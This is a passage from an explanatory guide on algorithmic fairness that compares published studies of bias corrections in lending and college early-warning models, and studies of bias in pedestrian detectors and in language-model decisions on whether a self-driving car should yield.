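Suppose loan officers' prejudice has lowered every score in group B by 0.05. Adding 0.05 to each of those scores would cancel that effect. But if B's scores are lower because its members have less wealth, the same addition would create a new difference in how the groups are treated.

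One objection is that the correction itself fails a common legal test of causation, which asks whether the decision would have been different if only the person's race had been different. With a threshold of 0.50, someone whose unadjusted score was 0.47 would get a loan in B but not in A. The lender could reply that a 0.47 in B means something different because prejudice lowered it, but a court would first have to accept the evidence for that. Another objection is that the 2015 decision used causality to limit what plaintiffs could claim, which does not imply that defendants may use race in a remedy.

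The method also depends on a causal model, and it is rarely possible to tell from the records alone which model is right. Xiang acknowledges that inferring causation from correlation is hard, particularly in machine learning. Her approach is useful for explaining why some adjustments are fairer than others, but less useful for predicting what US courts will accept. Since she wrote, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions has made any use of race harder to defend.

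### What the lender could defend

Suppose that A and B are ethnic groups and the lender offers ordinary consumer loans.

| Correction | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Test by group, then choose a better model or drop an input | strongest option, although the CFPB has not endorsed estimating group membership | strong if the lender meets the conditions of Article 4a |
| Reweigh or relabel the training data | disputed | Article 4a may allow the data use, but discrimination law is unsettled |
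| Set separate thresholds or reverse decisions by group | very hard to defend | very hard to defend without a national positive-action law |

The middle row is the most open to legal dispute. A US lender could argue that its model treats every applicant alike and that *Ricci* permits designing for fairness in advance. An opponent could argue that the lender changed the data by race to help one group, which the CFPB's comment on proxies may forbid. The lender's case is stronger if it corrected loan officers' biased decisions than if it altered accurate repayment records. In the EU, the main dispute would be whether "correction" covers only repairing a model or also adjusting each decision.

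The lender in the example could more simply lower the threshold from 0.50 to 0.40 for everyone. Nobody in A scored between those values, so the effect is the same as lowering the threshold for B alone to meet a floor of 85%. With real applicants, some people in A would also score in that range, so the lender would have to make more risky loans to achieve the same improvement for B.

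## Choose a correction and check that it works

The law rules out some corrections in some settings. An organisation should choose among the rest by how well each one works. Several research teams have compared corrections on the same data.

### An early comparison of 17 methods

In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 versions of 12 methods that repair data, change the training or modify outputs. They used eight tasks from five standard datasets and seven kinds of model, and repeated each run 50 times with a new split of the records each time.

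The corrections significantly narrowed the gap between groups in only 46% of cases and significantly reduced predictive performance in 53%. In a quarter of runs, the gap widened and performance fell.

When a correction narrows the gap but lowers accuracy, a tester has to judge whether the loss is acceptable. Chen and colleagues compared corrections with a deliberately crude method that replaces a random share of the model's predictions with the most common answer. This narrows gaps in selection rates because everyone whose prediction is replaced gets the same answer, whatever their group. A serious method should lose less accuracy for the same improvement in fairness. Reweighing either did so or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of runs, while one version of the calibrated correction did so in only 13%.

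The method that most often came first did so in only 30% of cases. Results also depended heavily on the choice of measure. When Chen and colleagues tuned the reject option to selection rates, it worsened both accuracy and the gap in selection rates in 1.3% of runs. The same version worsened both accuracy and the gap in error rates in 22.6% of runs. A developer therefore has to choose the measure before the correction.

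### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that many comparisons put group thresholds at an unfair disadvantage. Hardt helped invent the equalized-odds correction, which many other researchers assumed they could improve on.

One problem is that researchers usually made the thresholds satisfy equalized odds exactly but allowed other methods a small gap. In the lending example, exact equality with full scores cuts accuracy from 84.4% to 80.2%. If the lender accepts a gap of 5 percentage points in each error rate, it can use the thresholds that met the 85% floor, 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B. These give 83.2% accuracy and require no random decisions.

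The other problem is that the methods start from different models. Suppose a vendor offers the lender a model trained to equalize error rates, with 81% accuracy and a 5-point gap. The lender's own model has 84.4% accuracy and a 20-point gap, so neither model is better on both measures.

Unprocessing makes the two models comparable by undoing the vendor's fairness constraint. The tester keeps the vendor's scores but sets each group's threshold to maximize accuracy, ignoring the gap. If this raises the vendor's accuracy to 83%, the lender's scores are still more informative. The tester then sets thresholds on the lender's model that allow the same 5-point gap, and its accuracy is 83.2%, compared with the vendor's original 81%.

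Cruz and Hardt did this on a large scale. For each of five prediction tasks based on US census surveys, they trained 1,000 models using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They unprocessed all of them, picked the most accurate and set its group thresholds for each permitted gap. At every permitted gap, this model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. Further tests brought the total to 11,000 models and gave the same result.

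This contradicts a common view, repeated in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), that correcting bias during training typically gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness. In three of the five tasks, however, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that these methods helped by producing better scores, possibly because some use far more computing time. A developer should include such models among the candidates and then set thresholds on the best one.

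The finding is also consistent with the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, in which the equalized-odds correction came first in only 4% of cases. They used a version that changes yes-or-no decisions at random, without using the information in the scores.

Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds and used only tabular data. They suggest that standard models may already be close to the best possible on such data, which is the condition under which thresholds have an advantage in theory. This may not be true for images. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares methods on image models, but only one of them works on outputs, so the comparison can't settle the question.

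### Repaired data and private data

Most of the data repair results in a recent benchmark by Oldfield and colleagues describe the labels and give little information about a trained model's decisions. For example, optimized pre-processing raised the ratio of the groups' positive rates from 0.36 to 0.82 in census data. Learned fair representations cut the number of positive labels in the COMPAS data from 2,795 to 161, which would leave a model very few positive examples to learn from.

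Their one published comparison of trained models supports reweighing. They trained a logistic regression on census data with and without it, then tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. Reweighing kept most measures of the gap closer to zero across the range and left balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, about the same. That would help a lender that expects to change its threshold later.

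An organisation that can't share real records can release artificial ones with similar statistics, adding enough random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single person. The noise can widen gaps between groups. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) studied models trained on such private synthetic data. They tested eight corrections on four datasets with three kinds of classifier and 12 levels of privacy, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

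The corrections narrowed the gap between groups in true-positive rates in 73% of comparisons, and the gap in selection rates in 74%. Averaged over all comparisons, the true-positive gap shrank by 12 points and the selection gap by 9. The gap in accuracy grew by 2 points on average.

Output modification was the most reliable approach. Angelozzi and Arcolezi scored each result by its distance from perfect performance with no gap. The better of the reject option and the equalized-odds correction beat the best data repair in 73% of comparisons and the best training method in 79%. The reject option gave the most consistent improvements. This is plausibly because output modification works directly on predictions, whereas the other methods have to learn a correction from noisy records.

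The output methods had an advantage because the researchers tuned them on real records that the privacy guarantee did not cover. When they repeated the experiment with protected records, they reached the same conclusion. A developer would probably get somewhat worse figures, because the researchers picked the better method in each comparison after seeing the results.

### When thresholds make the gap worse

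Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations, covering areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. This correction, part of the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, sets thresholds by group. Two of the evaluations used the same law school data, so there were seven independent sources.

When Narla asked the tool to equalize selection rates, the result depended largely on the size of the original gap.

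| Selection gap before correction | Models tested | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Less than 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The gap fell from 35 points to 3 for one model of who passes the bar exam, but rose from 0.9 points to 3.1 for a model of defaults on agricultural loans.

The evidence at the bottom of the table is limited to four models on two lending datasets, and the three increases were 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points. A gap of half a point can hardly fall, so chance alone will tend to raise it. Narla's advice to measure the gap before correcting it is still sound, because a correction that has nothing to fix can only do harm. The five failures at the top of the table mostly reflect how Narla measured the gaps and set the thresholds, and they disappear under two of the checks described below.

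### Fairness theatre

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a correction going wrong, at a public college in Ontario, Canada. The college uses an early warning system to predict which new students will finish their programmes, so that advisors can offer help to the rest.

The college had bought a platform that chose and trained the model automatically. Staff could give it more data, but they could not choose or adjust the algorithm and saw little of how it worked. To correct bias, they could use the model's scores, their own student records and past outcomes, and they could change who got flagged.

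McConvey and colleagues could not experiment on the live system, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records and treated it as if a vendor controlled it. They tested each of six corrections on 42,138 students whose records they had set aside.

A positive prediction here means that the student will succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom the advisors never hear about. The table lists these students as "missed", as a share of all students in the group who did not finish.

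| Correction | Attribute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair: move one threshold for everyone | residency | missed domestic students rose from 44% to 50% |
| Decoupled classifiers: adjust scores separately by group | residency | no predictions changed |
| Reject option: reverse close decisions by group | residency | gap in predicted success widened from 16 to 21 points |
| Bias mitigation: replace predictions that seem to depend on group | residency | missed international students rose from 56% to 77% |
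| Bias scores: flip the predictions that look most biased | gender | missed women rose from 56% to 84%, missed men from 41% to 73% |
| Conformal prediction: aim for 50% positive predictions in every group | residency | more than half of all students flagged for help |

The bias-score method aimed for equal opportunity between men and women, and it cut the gap in true-positive rates from 3.5 points to 0.3. But it did this by predicting that nearly everyone would succeed, so most of the students who went on to drop out or fail would never have appeared on an advisor's list. A dashboard showing only the gap would make the correction look successful.

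McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the dashboard's measures converge while the errors that affect students persist or get worse. They blame contracts that leave a college responsible for fairness but able to change only the outputs, and they don't accuse anyone of deliberate deception. They reserve the term for corrections that improve the dashboard's measures, so it doesn't apply to the decoupled classifiers, which changed nothing.

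Conformal prediction failed for a more practical reason. At a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term, and advisors could no longer tell from the list who needed help most.

The reject option and the bias mitigation method both gave more predictions of success to international students, the group that already had the higher rate. The researchers had programmed both methods to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged, and international students were the smaller group. The model already predicted success for 92% of them and for 76% of domestic students, and McConvey and colleagues describe them as already advantaged on this measure. But students predicted to succeed are not offered help, and the system was already missing a larger share of the international students who went on to struggle. The college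 would have to decide which prediction counts as the benefit before correcting anything.

The researchers then set both methods to favour the group with the lower rate of predicted success. The reject option narrowed the gap to 9 points but missed 50% of struggling domestic students instead of 44%. The bias mitigation method changed nothing.

These two failures came from the researchers' own implementations, and a careful user of the reject option would name the protected group. The replica may also differ from the live system, and nobody observed how advisors would have responded. The college could have found the problems by counting the missed students in each group before and after the correction, because it holds the scores, group labels and outcomes behind every figure in the table. McConvey and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they argue that a college in this position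 couldn't detect such mistakes. They recommend contracts that require regular audits and give the buyer a right to have the model retrained, because the college could not have fixed the model.

### Match the correction to the situation

The choice depends first on what the organisation can change. A buyer that receives only yes-or-no decisions should ask for the scores before trying anything else, because corrections made without them lose more accuracy. An organisation that trains its own models can train several, including some on reweighed data, and compare them after unprocessing.

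The cause of the gap matters just as much, because a correction aimed at the wrong cause may close the gap without fixing the fault.

| Cause of the gap | Evidence for it | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions were biased | people with similar records got different labels depending on their group | a better label, or else relabelling or reweighing |
| The model predicts one group poorly | its scores separate good and bad cases less well in that group | more data or better inputs for that group |
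| The model uses group membership directly | changing only the group changes the output | dropping that input, or averaging over both groups |
| The groups differ in something relevant, such as income | the gap disappears among people with similar incomes | a decision about whether income should count |
| Records used at the time of decision contain errors | mistakes cluster in one database | correcting the records |

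The published comparisons measure accuracy against the labels, so they are least helpful when those labels are biased. A lender with biased labels should give more weight to evidence about repayment than to a benchmark's ranking.

The choice of correction also depends on whether the organisation knows each person's group. If it knows this at every decision, and the law lets it use that information, setting a separate decision threshold for each group is the best starting point for tabular data. If it has group labels only for past records, it can reweight those records or use the labels to choose among trained models. If it has no labels, it can't tell whether a correction has worked, so it should first obtain them for a sample of people.

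### Count what happened to each group

After a correction, the tester should count how many people in each group gained and how many lost, because a ratio or a gap between groups can hide these changes. In Narla's study, a model of consumer loans flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, close to parity, but it did so by raising the share of borrowers flagged from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when only 20% of borrowers defaulted.

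The fairness constraint may not have caused all of this. ThresholdOptimizer also switched from the standard threshold to one that maximised balanced accuracy, and that change alone tends to flag more people when defaults are rare. To separate the two effects, a tester would first set thresholds for balanced accuracy without the constraint, much as in unprocessing.

The lender can do this check most simply with a table showing how many repayers and defaulters in each group were approved before and after the correction. The correction has failed if the gap has closed but no more of B's repayers get loans, which is called levelling down.

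### Use new records, and look at small groups

The tester needs separate sets of records for training the model, setting the thresholds and measuring the result. ThresholdOptimizer's documented examples set the thresholds on the training records, and Narla did the same. This works badly for random forests, which can almost memorise their training data. In predictions of students' maths results, the forest was right about every training record, so its scores there could not be used to estimate the mistakes it would make on new students. The correction widened the gap between the sexes from 24 points to 36. When Narla set the thresholds on records held back from training, the gap fell to less than 1 point.

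In a failure of this kind, the gap is small on the records used for tuning and much larger on the test records. The drawback of holding records back is that it leaves fewer for training. In the same check, the other kinds of model improved less when thresholds were set on held-out records than when they weren't.

Small groups can make bias appear where there is none or hide bias that exists. Narla's test set from the COMPAS data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the reported gap was the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates, so one person could determine the result. The original figures showed the correction widening the gap for two of the three COMPAS models, but with groups of fewer than 30 people excluded, the gap narrowed for all three.

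A tester can reasonably leave small groups out of the main figure but still has to look at them. The Ontario college combined students with non-binary identities and students with no recorded gender into one category, which had 42 members in the test data. The reject option appeared to raise this group's true-positive rate from 67% to 72%, but the difference was only one student, from 12 of 18 to 13 of 18. The college could combine several years of records or review these cases individually.

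The tester should also check attributes that the correction did not target, because the tests with Themis showed that a classifier trained to avoid racial discrimination can still discriminate heavily by gender.

### Run it again

A correction that involves chance can give different results each time. Narla found that ThresholdOptimizer's results changed between identical runs, even with a fixed random seed for model training. The tool makes some decisions at random, and Narla had not set the separate seed that controls them.

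The tester should repeat the process with different splits of the data and report the range of results. If the gap is 3 points in one run and 12 in the next, a single good result is weak evidence that the correction works. Stable results don't guarantee that it works either. McConvey and colleagues ran a bias mitigation method with 20 different random seeds, and it helped the wrong group every time.

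### Keep measuring after launch

A correction that works at launch can stop working when the applicants change or a vendor retrains the model. Overall accuracy may stay the same while the gap between groups grows, so a dashboard that tracks only accuracy will not show the problem.

Narla proposes an alarm based on a running total. Suppose the lender will accept a selection gap of 10 points and allows 1 more for noise. Each month it adds any excess over 11 points to the total, and the alarm sounds when the total passes 10. If the gap grows to 14 points and stays there, the total rises to 3, 6, 9 and then 12, so the alarm sounds in the fourth month. A larger jump triggers it sooner. Some commercial tools, such as Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, test each batch of new data separately, which makes a small but lasting increase easier to miss.

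Narla tested the alarm on 21 corrected models with a simulated shift that undid 60% of each correction. The alarm flagged nine almost immediately because their gaps had never fallen below 10 points. It flagged five more within eight steps after the shift began. It never flagged the other seven, including one whose gap reached about 13 points near the end of the simulation. The test shows how the alarm behaves, but the study did not observe how often corrections fail in real use.

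Selection rates are easy to monitor because the lender knows them at once. True-positive rates take much longer to measure because the lender has to wait to see who repays.

### Follow the decision to the person

People often decide whether to follow a model's output, so corrected outputs can pass a test that the actual decisions would fail. Suppose the lender lowers B's threshold to 0.40, which adds 60 approvals and raises B's true-positive rate from 70% to 85%. If loan officers distrust these scores and refuse half of the 60 applicants, about 12 of the 24 repayers in that group of 60 lose their loans. The true-positive rate for actual lending then falls to 77.5%, although a test of the software's outputs would still show 85%.

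The lender should therefore record both the program's recommendation and the final decision, and compare how often officers overrule the program in each group. The college would also have to find out whether flagged students received help and whether it made a difference, because a fairer list does little for students if advisors have no time to call them.

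## Test a driving system for bias

A self-driving car's software must find the people in a camera image and then decide how to react to them. Testers therefore measure how often the software detects pedestrians from each group and how often it decides to stop for them. So far, researchers have mostly tested freely available software rather than commercial vehicles.

### How to score a detector

A pedestrian detector takes an image and returns a set of rectangular boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. To test it, people first draw a box around every pedestrian in the test images. The tester then measures how well the detector's boxes match, using a ratio called intersection over union:

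IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one

Suppose the labelled box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right. The two boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 3,000/5,000, or 60%. Most tests count a pedestrian as detected if the overlap is above 50%, so this one counts. If the box were 15 pixels off, the overlap would be 2,500/5,500, or 45%, and the tester would record a miss even though the detector had drawn a box there.

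The miss rate is the share of labelled pedestrians without a matching box. The tester calculates it separately for each group. Since a street image doesn't record anyone's age or sex, annotators have to judge both from appearance.

Statistical parity and equal opportunity, which are different measures in lending, are the same here. Every labelled box contains a real pedestrian, so a group's selection rate equals its true-positive rate. Equalized odds can't be tested because it also compares false-positive rates between groups, and a false positive might be a box around a lamp post, which doesn't belong to any group.

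Miss rates also depend on the confidence threshold, the minimum confidence at which a detector's box counts. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors at four thresholds. ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians when every box counted, but 61% when boxes needed a confidence of at least 0.75. A low threshold reduces misses, but the car may brake for people who aren't there. Miss rates from studies that use different thresholds are not comparable, and a tester should use the threshold the car will use.

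### The first test by skin tone

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) asked whether object detectors work equally well on people with light and dark skin. They used BDD100K, a collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area.

The images had no skin-tone labels, so the researchers paid online workers to add them. The workers used the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist designed to predict how easily skin burns in the sun. Types 1 to 3 counted as light and types 4 to 6 as dark. In an early trial on small images, even the same annotator gave different answers at different times. Wilson and colleagues therefore kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, so they tested detectors on relatively easy cases.

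Three workers judged the skin tone of each of 4,979 people in the training images. At least two workers agreed on a skin tone for 3,513 people, 2,724 with light skin and 789 with dark skin. The researchers themselves labelled the people in the validation images, which they used for testing. These people included 387 with light skin and 100 with dark skin.

Wilson and colleagues scored the detectors by average precision instead of miss rate. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct. As the tester lowers the confidence threshold, the detector finds more people but usually returns more false boxes too. Average precision summarises the results over the whole range of thresholds, and a detector that found everyone without a false box would score 100%. They calculated it for several levels of required overlap, including 50% and a stricter 75%.

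These are the averages for eight detectors that other researchers had trained on a general collection of photographs.

| People tested | Required overlap | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.6 points |
| All | 75% | 67.1% | 55.9% | 11.2 points |
| Only those in full view | 50% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 0.1 points |
| Only those in full view | 75% | 74.6% | 62.1% | 12.5 points |

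The detectors were almost equally good at finding people in the two groups, but they placed the boxes less accurately around people with dark skin. A loosely placed box still marks that somebody is there, but the car may misjudge the person's exact position. A news report that detectors are "worse at seeing" dark-skinned people would overstate this result.

Removing everyone who was partly hidden did not shrink the gap at 75% overlap, as the lower half of the table shows. This tested one possible explanation for the gap, that dark-skinned people in these images were more often partly hidden.

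Wilson and colleagues also checked whether the time of day explained the gap, using a detector they had trained on the driving images. At 75% overlap, this detector scored 59.8% for light skin and 53.5% for dark skin. In daytime images alone, the scores were 63.9% and 58.4%, so poor light at night can't explain most of the gap. In night-time images the gap reversed, to 41.7% for light skin and 53.2% for dark skin, but only 15 of the people in the night-time test images had dark skin.

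The whole test set was also small. The researchers calculated that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points, and one based on 387 people by 8 to 9. To confirm a true gap of 5 points, they would need about 4,000 people with dark skin and 12,000 with light skin. The error margins they published beside their scores are much narrower because they reflect only the randomness of training.

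Wilson and colleagues defend the result by pointing out that the gap appeared in every detector, throughout training, and on the larger set of training images. The agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight were tested on the same 100 dark-skinned people. If those people happened to be hard to box accurately, every detector would have shown a gap.

Wilson and colleagues then tried to reduce the gap with a form of reweighing. The training images contained about 3.5 times as many light-skinned people as dark-skinned ones, so errors on light-skinned people normally had more influence on what the detector learned. The researchers gave errors on dark-skinned people extra weight and retrained the detector ten times at each setting. These are the average scores at 75% overlap.

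| Weight on dark skin | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 59.8% | 53.5% | 6.3 points |
| 2 | 60.8% | 55.7% | 5.1 points |
| 3 | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 63.0% | 57.3% | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 62.1% | 56.3% | 5.8 points |

Most of the gap remained, but a weight of 3 improved the scores for both groups rather than levelling down. This improvement means that part of the poor performance on dark-skinned people came from how much their errors counted in training, not only from having too few examples of them.

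### Children are missed far more often than adults

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested more attributes on many more people. They ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Four recognise many kinds of object, and four were built to detect pedestrians.

Two annotators labelled the sex and age of people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. This produced 16,070 sex labels and 20,115 age labels, but only 591 of the age labels were for children. For skin tone, the researchers used 3,513 existing labels on American images. Wilson and colleagues had collected the same number of light and dark labels from online workers. The table gives the revised paper's figures for the share of each group that each detector missed.

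| Detector | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 5.21% | 3.80% |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 8.33% | 4.44% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 5.91% | 3.30% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 5.21% | 3.04% |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 42.55% | 43.98% |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 61.38% | 64.77% |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 52.94% | 54.88% |
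| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 59.65% | 59.44% |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 30.15% | 29.71% |

On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. Li and colleagues describe the rate for children as "20.14% higher", but this is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the rate for children is 85% higher. Across eight detectors and four datasets, the miss rate was higher for children in all 32 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 30.

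Choosing a detector by its gap alone would be a mistake. CSP has the smallest gap between children and adults, at 12.68 points, but it missed half of the children. Faster R-CNN has a larger gap and missed children five times as often as adults, but it missed only 26% of children, so a child would be safer in front of a car that used it.

The gap is probably due to size. Detectors have trouble with small objects because a small box contains less information, and Li and colleagues found that both children and undetected pedestrians tended to have smaller boxes. They didn't compare children with adults whose boxes were the same size, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap size explains. Even if size explained the whole gap, that wouldn't excuse it in the way a difference in qualifications might excuse a gap in hiring, because the car has to avoid hitting children however small they appear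 in the image.

### Night, rain and small numbers

By day, the detectors missed nearly equal shares of men (17.24%) and women (17.32%). At night they missed 33.20% of men and 36.57% of women, a gap of 3.37 points. All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. Li and colleagues also found that the gap grew as image contrast fell. When day and night images were combined, the gap was only 1.19 points, which mostly hid the difference at night.

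The evidence on children at night is much weaker. The average gap between children and adults was 22.45 points by day and 25.48 at night, and Li and colleagues conclude that low light makes the bias against children worse. But the published percentages imply that the night images contained only 71 children. YOLOX missed 39 of them, or 55%, and the usual calculation gives a margin of

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 71) = 0.12

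The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 67%. With so few children, a 3-point change in the gap is far too small to detect, and the gap grew at night for five detectors but shrank for three. Detectors clearly miss many more children than adults at night, but the gap may not be wider than it is by day.

The figures for rain are even less certain. Every published miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which fits a sample of 20 children, and a sample that small has a margin of error of about 20 points. Li and colleagues reasonably describe the effect of rain on the gaps as slight, but they had too little data to detect a moderate one.

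They also argue that their results challenge the idea of a trade-off between fairness and performance, because detectors had both lower miss rates and smaller gaps in daylight. But that finding comes from comparing easy images with hard ones. The trade-off concerns what happens when a developer changes a model and tests it on the same images, so the daylight results can't show whether it exists.

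### The skin-tone result that disappeared

*Bias Behind the Wheel* first appeared online on 5 August 2023, and its third version followed on 4 April 2024. The first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. In the revised results, they missed light-skinned pedestrians 0.44 percentage points more often.

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, account for the reversal. In the first version, each missed 38.78% of dark-skinned pedestrians. In the revision, they missed 3.80% and 4.44%, respectively. Those two changes lower the average miss rate for dark-skinned pedestrians across all eight detectors by 8.7 points, slightly more than the 7.96-point change in the gap. The other six detectors' results barely changed. In dry weather, for example, none of their miss rates for dark-skinned pedestrians changed by more than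 0.4 points.

The revised paper gives no reason for the new figures. YOLOX's miss rate for adults in dry weather also fell, from 28.30% to 10.45%, so the changes went beyond skin tone.

Anyone who cites the study should use the revised figures, but the older ones had already been publicised. King's College London's press release *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported a skin-tone gap of just over 7.5% that grew significantly in low light. It named the shortage of dark-skinned people in training images as a major cause. The revised results show no average skin-tone gap for that shortage to explain, and at night the detectors missed light-skinned people 3.16 percentage points more often than dark-skinned people.

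The revised average doesn't prove that every detector treats the groups equally either. Five detectors missed light-skinned people more often and three missed dark-skinned people more often, so the differences largely cancelled out. Only three differences were statistically significant, and in all three the detector missed light-skinned people more often. CSP's miss rate was 3.39 percentage points higher for dark-skinned people, but that difference could be due to chance.

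The revision also fits better with the 2019 study because both show almost no average gap when the required overlap is 50%. Wilson and colleagues found a larger gap only under stricter overlap requirements, which Li and colleagues did not test.

Later researchers can also misreport these results when they cite them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues write that the 2019 study found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. However, the 2.8-point gap in that study covers images from all times of day, and at night the detector did better on people with dark skin.

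### Pose and hidden body parts

Bias can also depend on what a pedestrian is doing. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested this on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities, far too many to label easily by hand. The dataset already marked 17 points on each body, such as the knees and ankles, and recorded whether each was visible. The researchers could sort people automatically by measuring angles between these points.

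They classified a person's legs as aligned if both knees were nearly straight and the legs were close together, which usually means standing still. Most other positions suggested walking. They also classified elbows as bent or straight, and noted whether each person was seen from the side or from the front or back.

The detectors did worse on people who had aligned legs or straight elbows, or who were seen from the side. The side view matters most for safety, because people crossing in front of a car usually appear side-on.

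Miss rates rose more when the lower body was hidden than when the head was. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, ALFNet's miss rate was about 32 percentage points higher for people whose left ankle was hidden, but only about 4 points higher for people whose nose was. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest overall miss rate of the eight detectors and the smallest gaps. Its miss rate was about 9 points higher when the left ankle was hidden. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a hidden ankle, because a parked car that hides an ankle often hides both legs.

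With nearly 195,000 people, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report a measure of size called Cohen's h. For miss rates a and b, it is

h = 2 × (arcsin √a − arcsin √b)

and they treat values of 0.6 or more as a high impact. The formula gives more weight to a gap between low rates than to an equally wide gap between middling ones. In Li and colleagues' results, for example, Faster R-CNN's gap between children and adults gives an h of 0.61, while PRNet's gives 0.33, although the two gaps differ by only about 4 points. The measure helps a tester rank gaps, but it can't replace the miss rates themselves, because PRNet is still far more likely to miss a child.

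### Test the decision to stop

A self-driving car that has detected a pedestrian still has to decide whether to give way. Some researchers now propose leaving such decisions to general-purpose language models, hoping the models will apply common sense to situations that nobody programmed the car to handle. However, a model that learns from human behaviour may also learn human bias.

*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases this concern on studies of human drivers. One US study from 2015 found that Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians at crossings because drivers were less likely to yield to them. Other studies found that drivers' behaviour varied with a pedestrian's sex, age, eye contact and smile. Longer waits are insulting and also unsafe, since an impatient pedestrian may step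 out when it is dangerous.

Yoldas and colleagues built a benchmark called FairYield to test language models for the same bias. They started with 23,812 dashboard images, each with one labelled pedestrian, and picked 3,346 in which the pedestrian was close to the car and started to cross in the next frames. A model that can interpret images wrote a short description of each scene. The researchers removed any mention of the pedestrian's sex, along with scenes whose description revealed that the driver needed to stop, which left 3,157 descriptions.

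They then made copies of each description, adding a different personal characteristic to each, such as the pedestrian's sex, religion or disability. This is the same idea as the input-change testing used on loan programs. The researchers asked four language models whether the car should stop, and took whichever answer each model gave the higher probability.

Three of the models nearly always stopped. The fourth, Qwen-3, stopped for a typical group about 70% of the time, and its decisions varied widely between groups. It stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose sex was not given, but for only 61% of those described as women. Since the scenes were otherwise identical, adding this detail must have changed the decision in at least 31% of them.

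Some of that effect may not be bias against women, because any extra sentence might make the model respond less to the traffic. Comparing women with men is fairer, since both descriptions contain an extra detail. Almost all of Qwen-3's differences between groups were statistically significant, including the one between women and men.

The gaps were much smaller for the other models. Mistral stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men. GPT-4o stopped about half a percentage point less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones. That difference was statistically significant, but the seven characteristics produce 214 pairs to compare for each model. If a model had no bias, about 11 of those pairs would still look significant at the 5% level by chance, and Yoldas and colleagues do not describe a correction for this. Differences of half a point are therefore weak evidence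 of bias, unlike Qwen-3's much larger gaps.

Images are harder to test, because researchers can't easily photograph the same scene with only the pedestrian's characteristics changed. Yoldas and colleagues instead asked each of four image-reading models whether the pedestrian meant to cross, and whether the car needed to stop to let them cross safely. If the model answered yes to both, they asked it separately whether the car should stop and which groups the pedestrian probably belonged to. A consistent model would then always answer that the car should stop.

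None of the models came close. For a typical group, the best model stopped 30% of the time and the worst 1%, after each had accepted that stopping was necessary. A model this inconsistent should not control a car, regardless of how it performs on tests for bias.

The differences between groups varied by model. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of pedestrians it classified as having fair white skin and for none it classified as having very dark skin. SPHINX stopped for 20% of those it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as white. Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35% of women and 28% of men, although the text model Qwen-3 stopped for women less often than for any other group in its comparison by sex.

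These results are less reliable than those from written descriptions, as Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge, because the scenes differ in other ways. If a model tends to classify skin as darker in dim pictures, for example, an effect of lighting would look like an effect of skin tone. The method also requires the model to guess people's characteristics. GPT-4o's safeguard against stereotyping blocked such guesses, so the researchers could not test it for bias this way.

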